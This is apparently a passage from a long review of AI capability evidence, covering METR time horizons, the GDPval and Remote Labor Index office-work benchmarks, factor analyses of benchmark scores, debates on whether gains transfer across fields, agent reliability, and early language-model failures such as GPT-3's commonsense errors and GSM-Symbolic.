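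Even if one laboratory, Anthropic, is far ahead, as has also been suggested, that cannot explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, because Naam compared each company's internal results with benchmark predictions for its own models. Naam also compared the internal results with the best model from any company, which gave ratios of 133 and 177, about four times as large. A rival's lead could explain that fourfold difference, but not the rest of the gap.

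Anthropic could be ahead in another way, if its agents handle messy internal work better than OpenAI agents with the same benchmark scores. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders cannot test this. METR's estimate for Anthropic doesn't answer the question either, because a company's models can improve twice as fast on an index and still fail many of its researchers' requests.

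The remaining gap probably comes from the work itself. METR's agents get instructions meant to be complete, while a researcher's request may depend on last week's results or an unstated preference. The number of tasks that succeeded only after an intervention also supports this explanation. If missing information is the main problem, better access to a company's records and conversations could lengthen the internal horizon even without a stronger model.

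Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. But the growth rate depends heavily on the threshold. By the same rough calculation from the published percentages, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, while the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's own trend. Impossible requests would produce this pattern, because they hold down the 80% horizon however good the agents become. If they made up 20% of all requests in both months, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks more than doubled, from 19 minutes to 44.

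## Paid office work outside software

Most people who work at a computer produce things like price quotes, reports, drawings and videos, rather than software or AI research. A program can seldom check whether such work is good. Two tests of it appeared in autumn 2025, and their results seem to disagree. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects.

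### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers. They come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The published scores come from the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public.

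The professionals estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average. The paper gives two different averages for the public tasks, 6.7 and 9.5 hours, but half of these tasks take five hours or less.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task for an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The model gets a spreadsheet of prices and a prospective client's request for a quote. It has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return the quote as an Excel file. An expert in the same occupation then compares the model's file with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

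The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced the work, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They also often disagreed about quality. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time on average.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored the 47.6% in the first results. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Many later results come from Artificial Analysis' adaptation of the test, which rates models only against one another and so doesn't show how often a model matches a professional. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a score of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on this version.

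A win rate also overstates how much time a model saves, because somebody has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time for a person who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × human time

For GPT-5, this comes to about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, compared with 404 for a person working alone. The model was 90 times as fast as a person but reduced the total time by only about a tenth. With a 74% win rate and the other times unchanged, the saving would be 46%. Even a model that always won would save only 72%, because a person would still have to review its work. The formula is pessimistic in assuming that people start again from scratch, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that nobody catches.

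### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses finished jobs instead of newly written tasks. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. The final 240 projects include video, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. The researchers left out work that requires a team or contact with the client. They also left out content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects. The projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost an average of $633.

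One project, which took the freelancer 22 hours, is to redesign an apartment. The client supplies a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wants three designs for the bathroom and six furniture layouts. Each bathroom design needs at least three realistic pictures, a board showing the materials, and a 3D model in two formats. The chosen layout also needs separate plans for the lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet. The floor plan is metric, but the layouts have to be in feet and inches. The brief requires more than 30 files.

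Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether the agent's version satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable. Nearly every project fails, and two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every project that evaluators had passed, and found no wrongly failed work in a sample of 50.

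Manus, a commercial AI agent, was the first leader, with 2.5%. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. A government order suspending access to Fable 5 had interrupted its evaluation. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable 5's initial score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects, and failing all the others would have lowered it to 14.6%, which is still above Opus 4.8's score.

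Part of the rise since 2025 comes from a better set-up. In the first tests, many agents had a default limit of one hour, and none could spend more than $30 per project. In the new tests, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. The Center for AI Safety raised Fable 5's budget because the model costs more to run, but the extra money may still explain part of its lead over the others.

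None of the three AI models produced an acceptable apartment design. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but made it with an image generator. Its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5's plans and 3D models were the best of the three.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by professionals from their own work | Past freelance projects |
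| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, drawings, audio |
| Graders decide | Which version is better | Whether a client would accept the AI's version |
| Best score in 2025 paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later score | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |

The gap is just as wide when the same model is tested on both. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. GPT-5.2, released four months later, won 50% of its GDPval comparisons and tied another 21%. On Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, at a lower reasoning setting, it completed 2.5% of the projects, which is six compared with GPT-5's four.

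The question graders were asked does not explain the gap, and may make it look smaller than it is. When a second group of experts examined the work with which GPT-5 had lost on GDPval, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23% they preferred GPT-5's version, and in most of the rest they called it usable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so only around 18% of its work was unfit for use. If graders had decided only whether the work was acceptable, its score might have been above 80%. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index apply a stricter test than acceptability, since they also hold the work to the freelancer's standard.

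The context given to the model also explains little of the gap, because both tests supply nearly everything the model needs to know. This makes both easier than an ordinary job. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context themselves. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but this is the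 most recent of these results and includes the strongest public models.

Project size probably affects AI success rates, though not only because larger projects take more hours. Win rates on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but success on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a freelancer had needed. The number of separate parts may matter more than the hours, because a client may reject a whole project over one bad file, much as one failed test in SWE-CoWork meant the whole assignment failed.

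The most convincing explanation is that the two benchmarks require different kinds of output. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which language models do well and which the Remote Labor Index mostly left out. In the first round of the freelance projects, 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. Some deliverables showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The successes were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

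Models also have trouble checking visual work. GPT-5's losses on GDPval were mainly due to formatting. Its win rate rose by five percentage points when OpenAI told it to check its documents as images and let it choose the best of several attempts. The Center for AI Safety used an AI agent, adjusted to match human verdicts on older models, to grade the freelance projects. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so AI grading is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much work they can do.

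### Time horizons in other fields

In July 2025, before either test came out, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found similarly large differences between fields. It applied METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, to benchmarks that other groups had built. Time horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months.

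For computer use, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs designed for people, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

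These figures are rough. Several benchmarks had no measured human times, so METR estimated them. For one set of mathematics problems, a METR researcher assumed that the hardest question took five times as long as the easiest. Many benchmarks also published only an overall score, which doesn't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For those, METR used the average slope from its own software tasks, 0.6.

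That assumption can change a horizon a great deal. Suppose a model gets 80% on a benchmark whose tasks all take people ten minutes. Its horizon is about 50 minutes if the slope is 0.6 and about four hours if the slope is 0.3. METR warns of large errors when a horizon is far from the typical length of a benchmark's tasks.

The choice of fields is another weakness. Benchmarks tend to cover work that is easy to test and score, which is also easier to train AI to do. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly don't test. AI could be improving much more slowly in those fields without the data showing it.

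METR's current page on time horizons still refers readers to the 2025 estimates for other fields. AI models have clearly improved at computer use since then. According to 中财网's *GPT-6Astra发布 AI加速替代数字劳动力* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, the successor to one of the two computer-use benchmarks METR had used. Without data on how long the new tasks take humans, that score can't be converted into a time horizon or used to measure how much of the gap is left.

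A time horizon may be meaningless for some work. METR left out video benchmarks because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. The Center for AI Safety decided against calculating horizons for freelance projects for a similar reason. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional but is still beyond current agents, which can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

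### Transfer from coding, or training for the office

Of these results, the rise on the Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that gains in coding carry over to other work. The index scores agents on 230 private projects, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. The agents were also coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with an added tool for using graphical programs. An agent that writes good code can use code to build a chart, edit a sound file or construct a 3D model. However, developers could have trained their models on similar design work, and the study did not separate the effects of better models and the better set-up.

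Direct training is a more plausible explanation for some of the gains on documents and spreadsheets. GDPval's 220 scored tasks are public, and any developer can pay professionals to write more like them. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, has tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Brand and Burnham gave its top score as 30% in February 2026, when all 480 tasks were public. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page showed 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, although on a revised version of the test. Training aimed at such tasks would make a rise this fast easier, but neither source shows that any developer did this.

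Scores are lower on a broader set of professions. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%. The tasks may be harder than Mercor's, so the difference is only weak evidence that skill in banking and law doesn't carry over to other professions.

Coding and office scores can also move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on its coding index but scored about 45 points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of GDPval. On the usual scale for such ratings, graders would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its lower score may reflect less work on each document rather than less ability.

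The similar growth rates METR found across fields could have come from one general improvement that raised scores in all of them, or from developers training for each field separately. Tesla's self-driving system provides no evidence either way, because it is not a language model that learned to code first.

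## Why gains carry over in some cases and not in others

By late 2026 a mathematician and a language model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet no tested model could produce acceptable plans for redesigning an apartment. Researchers have proposed four explanations for differences like this: a single general ability, rewards that a program can check, separate training for each thing measured, and a lack of context and on-the-job learning. Each predicts something different about where gains should carry over.

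### The cases side by side

| Case | Can anyone check success quickly? | How complete is the specification? | Workplace knowledge needed | Cost of failure | How far gains carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exam questions | Yes, with an answer key | Complete | None | Almost none | Almost fully for the strongest models, in school arithmetic |
| Open problems in mathematics | Yes, if the proof is in Lean | Complete goal, unknown route | None | Some computation | Very far, though models fully solved only 6% of one long list |
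| Small models trained to fix bugs, on other coding tasks | Yes, with tests | Complete | Little | Almost none | Hardly at all |
| Patches for open-source projects | Partly, with tests | Mostly complete | Project conventions | A reviewer's time | Partly: maintainers would merge about half of those that pass |
| Assignments in a simulated company | Partly, with tests | Scattered among colleagues | A lot | Someone must recheck the work | Barely: 7.9% completed |
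| Tasks from OpenAI's researchers | Varies | Often incomplete | A lot | Researchers' time and computation | Partly: 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks finished unaided |
| Designing AI evaluations | No | Open | Some | A misleading test | Slightly: "borderline" quality |
| Office documents | Only with an expert's judgement | Nearly complete | Little | Rework, sometimes a serious error | Far: 74% wins or ties |
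| Freelance design and media projects | Only with a client's judgement | Nearly complete | Little | A rejected job | Barely, but rising: 15.8% completed |
| Medical advice to the public | Often only later | Symptoms missing | The patient's situation | Possibly a life | No measured benefit with 2024 models |

Most of the entries are rough judgements, and the results come from models of different ages. The success rate needed also depends on how much harm a failure does. A 6% success rate is useful for open problems, but a chatbot that gave the right medical advice 60% of the time could do a lot of harm.

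### One general ability

If one ability drives most scores, a model that gets better at coding should get better at nearly everything else, though not by the same amount. The evidence comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain scores on many tests.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a single factor explains 90% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks. The paper also cites a larger analysis by Ilić and Gignac that put the figure at 66%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives almost 70%, and finds two smaller factors that also exceed what chance would produce. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers the widest range of tests, gives the lowest figure, about half.

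| Analysis | Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one factor | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 | 19 | 90% | 10% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 156 | 75% | 25% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 591 | 66% | 34% |
| Epoch AI | up to 39 | not given | about 50% | about 50% |

The share falls as the number of benchmarks rises, but arithmetic accounts for little of that. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first factor explains

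r + (1 − r) / K

of the variation. With r at 0.5, that is 60% for 5 benchmarks and 51% for 39. The rest of the fall probably reflects a wider range of skills and a different mix of models. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

For comparison, a single factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores on mental tests. In AI, the factor may have weakened. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that it explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks for models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, far too few to establish a change.

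Epoch AI treats most of the remaining half as noise, because the smaller components were no larger than those in random data. But in this kind of analysis, a skill that only one benchmark measures would look much like noise. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by analysing answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. One general factor plus a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks described the data best. The general factor rose steadily with model size, but progress on one benchmark could go with worse performance on another. Many of the models are modified copies of a few open ones, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 separately developed models would.

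### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns the idea of a general factor into a single score for each model. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that it combines 41 benchmarks, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three numbers together from the published scores, without using release dates or computing power. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

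For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. To go from 20% to 80%, a model's capability must rise by about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The same gain in the index can therefore look like slow progress on one test and fast progress on another.

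*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the method to look for sudden accelerations in progress. That is a reasonable use, but the index can't show that there is only one ability, because the formula gives each model only one number.

The formula shows why a low score in one field is weak evidence against a general ability. GPT-5.2 did well on office documents and failed nearly all the freelance projects, but both results could come from one ability if the freelance projects are much harder. A better test is whether training that raises one score also raises others. The small models that other groups had trained to fix bugs mostly got worse at other coding tasks. Of all the cases, this is the hardest to explain with a single ability, although pre-training could still produce a general ability that later narrow training doesn't improve.

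### What correlated scores leave open

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was about as high across subjects as within them. This correlation does not by itself show that a gain in one subject causes gains in the others, or that performance on unmeasured work must be improving too.

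Suppose a developer releases one model a year for four years. One team adds ten points to its coding score each year, and another team, using separate data, adds ten points to its contract law score. The correlation between the two scores is 1, although neither team's work raised the other's score. A third skill that nobody trained or tested, such as negotiating with suppliers, might not have improved at all.

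Epoch AI distinguishes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, developers can only improve one underlying ability, and doing so improves all the others. In the contingent case, each ability needs its own work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both cases.

The wide spread of the models' release dates makes the correlations even less informative. Epoch AI points out that the models on METR's chart run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

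Epoch AI did find one weak sign of a contingent world. After removing the general factor, it found a second pattern, of borderline statistical significance, in which models were good at agent tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" of the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and as of late 2025 its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. A year later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but outsiders can't tell whether coding skill eventually carried over or Anthropic invested in mathematics.

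An unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for would be a better test, but outsiders don't know what developers train on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias any collection of unusual benchmarks. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on one kind of task and test it on others.

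### Rewards that a program can check

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that AI improves fastest where it can practise. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he says a model must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. In a version of the post on MarketNews, he writes that tasks without such rewards depend on the "neural net magic of generalization" or on weaker methods such as imitation.

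Karpathy added a second condition in an April 2026 interview (Karpathy, 2026, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He said uneven abilities come from "some combination of 'verifiable' plus 'labs care.'" His example is chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He says OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data, though some people credited general progress. He also finds that agents write code that works but is bloated and brittle, probably because there is no good reward for elegance yet. A month after the interview, he joined Anthropic to work on pre-training, according to dmarcos's forum thread *I've joined Anthropic* (2026).

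If Karpathy is right, reinforcement learning on one checkable subject should help little with very different subjects. Hu et al. (2026) tested this in *Breaking Barriers* by comparing openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, and by training models on one subject at a time and testing them on several. In both tests, the models improved a lot on tasks like those in training. On other tasks the gains were inconsistent, and they could disappear when a subject required a different pattern of reasoning.

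Results from coding suggest that the training technique and the task a model is trained on both affect whether gains carry over. When Shibaev and colleagues trained a model on examples of completing half-written methods, it improved by 14.5 points at that task but lost 22.8 points at repairing damaged methods. Training the same model on repairs made it 5 points better at writing methods from a description. Of the seven models from other groups, only DeepSWE-Preview, which its makers trained with reinforcement learning, had more gains than losses on other tasks. But it also started from a different base model, and two of its three gains were under one point, so this is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation.

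Surge AI, which sells training data, reports a more encouraging result. It trained a model on office-type tasks using examples and reinforcement learning. The model gained 17.3 points on unseen tasks of the kind it had practised, and it also improved on three outside benchmarks. Like the training tasks, however, those benchmarks test the use of software tools, and one of them, Toolathlon, shares its name with the training collection. The result therefore shows transfer only to similar tasks.

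None of these experiments matched the scale of a leading developer's training, and practice on thousands of varied tasks might carry over more widely than practice on one. Still, their results fit the pattern in the table better than a single general ability does. They also fit the forecast in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that, by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% time horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is far longer than the working week reported for METR's broader set of tasks.

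Office documents are the hardest case for this explanation. No program can check whether a quote or a report is good, yet models do well at both. Karpathy's answer is that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", for instance with a panel of language models as judges. But if nearly any task can count as checkable, the explanation has little predictive power unless it specifies in advance how good a substitute for a real check has to be.

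### Many separate efforts

Karpathy's phrase "labs care" suggests a less flattering explanation of AI's breadth: models do well at many things because developers have trained them for each one. In a December 2025 post, also on MarketNews, Karpathy wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks because a benchmark is almost by definition a task with an automatic check. Developers can therefore build very similar training tasks without copying any of its questions.

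Developers spend heavily on environments for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, in an Epoch AI newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. Spending on that scale would make little sense if training on a few subjects improved performance on all the others. The spending is not conclusive evidence against broad generalisation, though, because a developer might also buy many different environments because variety produces general skill.

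If this account is right, scores should climb quickly once a test becomes popular, and models should do worse on new tests built differently. Both have happened. The top score on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of office work, more than doubled in about seven months, though on a revised version of the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched the leading models on one set of original coding tasks but scored far below them on another.

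Targeted training is a weaker explanation for progress on open problems in mathematics. Developers train models intensively on mathematics, but what the models learned from problems with known answers carried over to open ones, such as the unit distance problem. That is still transfer within one subject, so it does not show whether the next subject would need its own billion dollars of training.

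If AI progress is broad because of many separate efforts, Epoch AI expects it to remain broad for as long as developers can pay for those efforts. AI would then lag on tasks where good training data are expensive or too few customers want the work done.

### Context and learning on the job

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks the main thing language models lack is the ability to learn from experience. He spent over a hundred hours building tools around them to tidy transcripts and find clips worth sharing for his show, and rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might start at the same level, but would improve with feedback over several months.

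Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that developers would have no reason to pay to train models in Excel or web browsing if models were about to learn on the job as people do. Without that ability, he says, models will struggle with most jobs, because so many tasks are particular to one workplace. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether dots on a slide are really macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel counters that nobody will build a new training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, and that people are valuable because they don't need special training for each task.

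He considers the objection that it is more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for using browsers and terminals, but not for knowledge specific to one company. A reader commenting below the essay gives two stronger replies. Models might learn enough within a single task by reading and taking notes, without changing their weights. And a large group of agents could notice a missing skill, build the training for it and update the model, which might be faster than human learning even if it used a thousand times as much data.

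Patel's account fits the research tasks at OpenAI, where many attempts succeeded only after a person stepped in, and METR's 2025 trial, in which models lacked undocumented knowledge of projects that developers had known for years. It also explains why GPT-5 did worse on office documents when the instructions left out details. But missing facts are a different problem from an inability to learn, because a company can supply the facts by giving an agent access to its files, and the agent would still be unable to learn.

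Results from the simulated company suggest that neither explanation is complete. GPT-6 Astra completed no more assignments when it had all the requirements from the start. The freelance projects fit these explanations even less well, because their briefs left out very little and the best agent still failed most of the projects. Corrupted files and misshapen 3D models are failures of basic skill, which months of working in the client's office might not fix.

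Checkable rewards and missing context together explain more of the results in the table than any single factor does. Mathematics has excellent checks and requires no knowledge of a workplace, while the simulated company has only partial checks and its requirements are hidden among 26 colleagues. General ability from pre-training probably improves results everywhere, including on office documents. To separate these effects, someone would have to give the same agents the same jobs with and without a company's records, and see whether they improved over several months.

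### Capability, reliability and adoption

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between what a model can do, how dependably it does it, and how widely people use it. Gains may carry over in one of these respects and not in another. Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks at least once on many of Toptal's coding tasks but every time on only a few, which shows the gap between the first two.

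*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues, tested 14 models on whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes to a task, fail in predictable ways and avoid severe errors. Recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the tests need repeating on newer ones.

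The usual reply is that reliability is improving too. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% time horizons, and expects the same at higher success rates. Karpathy is less optimistic about the work involved. In remarks quoted in the forum thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, he describes improving reliability as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does each nine after that.

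METR's curve shows how both views can be right. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. Dividing that by METR's average slope of 0.6 makes the 99% horizon 7.7 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a model that can do a task half the time will be followed about 2 years and 9 months later by one that can do it 99% of the time. With the shallower slope of Claude Opus 4.6, the delay is just over four years. These figures are only illustrative, because METR does not trust its curve at such high success rates. The data from inside OpenAI are less favourable still, since the 80% horizon there hardly grew between March and October, though some requests may have been impossible, which would lower the measured horizon.

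Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most with Patel about adoption. They expect even very capable AI to spread slowly, because organisations have to change how they work and have good reason to be careful in risky fields. Patel calls this explanation "cope" and thinks companies would already use AI more widely if it could do the work. He notes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and argues that a model as good as a person would be easier to hire than a person, since it could read all of a company's messages in minutes.

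Evidence from software supports both explanations, slow organisational change and unreliable agents. Firms that adopted coding agents produced more code without clearly completing more tasks, and their reviews took longer, which looks like a failure to adjust. But reviewers also asked for more revisions, and firms would also give little work to a new employee who needed that much checking. Where agents are unreliable, slow adoption is partly a sensible response to their mistakes, and figures on how many companies use AI don't show how much of it is reluctance to change.

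## Early failures of language models and what became of them

If missing checks and missing context explain most of the weak results of 2026, those weaknesses may be harder to fix than earlier ones. Since 2020, critics have published many examples of tasks that language models could not do, and some critics said the models never would. Later results on those tasks give some idea of how to tell a temporary limitation from a lasting one.

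### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis published one of the first lists of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). They gave the model short everyday stories to continue. In one, someone wants to serve dinner in the living room, but the dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3's solution was to remove the door and cut it in half with a table saw. In another, someone drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, and in GPT-3's continuation the person is then dead. Marcus and Davis argued that more data would make such models more fluent but not trustworthy.

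In March 2022 a post on a statistics blog, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, described retesting GPT-3 on old failures, including some from Marcus and Davis. GPT-3 had once invented reasons why Donald Trump's tweets would help the North Korean economy, but now it answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The author wondered whether OpenAI had patched the well-known examples. A more innocent possible explanation is that OpenAI had recently switched its customers to a version trained on human ratings, which gave better answers in general.

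Testing models on new questions of the same kind is the only way to tell the two explanations apart. In 2026 the best models answered nearly all the easy prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly, so the improvement goes well beyond the published examples.

### An object on a moving table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text, even one as advanced as a "GPT-5000", would never learn that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text explains this.

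By 2023 ordinary chatbots answered the question correctly. Perhaps no text states the rule, but many texts describe cups on trays and luggage on carts, and a model can predict such text better if it has learned that objects move with whatever carries them. Better general training is enough to explain the improvement. The original question is now a poor test because the interview is on the internet.

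LeCun's wider argument doesn't depend on the table example. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he compared the roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train a large model with the 10^15 bytes a four-year-old has taken in by eye, about 50 times as much. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in useful information. But some related tasks are still hard for models. Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well* describes QuantiPhy, a test in which a model has to estimate sizes, speeds and accelerations from a video and one given fact, such as the diameter of a pool ball. Models do this poorly, though they are improving. Estimating a speed from video is a different skill from answering a question about a table, and text alone may well be a bad way to learn it.

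### Arithmetic and counting letters

Mind Matters (2020) quotes the programmer Kevin Lacker, who asked GPT-3 which number comes before a million and got "Nine hundred thousand and ninety-nine". Lacker added that, as far as he knew, no neural network had learned from data to add or multiply numbers with many digits, but he did not predict whether one would. Consistent with his observation, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly in OpenAI's own 2020 tests but got only about 9% of five-digit sums right.

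Early language models made arithmetic errors partly because they process text in tokens, chunks that usually contain several characters. A long number may be split in awkward places, and a model that answers immediately has to work out every carried digit before it writes the first digit of the answer. Models can now get around this by writing out the intermediate steps or by writing code for a computer to run. Running code gives the user the answer without the model doing the arithmetic itself.

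Language models miscount letters for a similar reason. In 2024 many people noticed that leading chatbots counted two r's in "strawberry", a word that the model receives as a few tokens rather than ten letters. A reasoning model can spell the word out and count. However, once the example was famous, a model could also give the right answer from memory. In August 2025 the sociologist Kieran Healy posted an exchange in which the newly released GPT-5 kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's. ChatGPT sent questions that looked easy to a faster version of GPT-5 that did little reasoning, so it didn't always use the reasoning that could have corrected such errors.

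### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In October 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 of GSM8K's word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. The researchers then added details that sound relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones and gave 185.

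Irrelevant details lowered scores by up to 65 points for the weakest models, and by about 17 points for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models at the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

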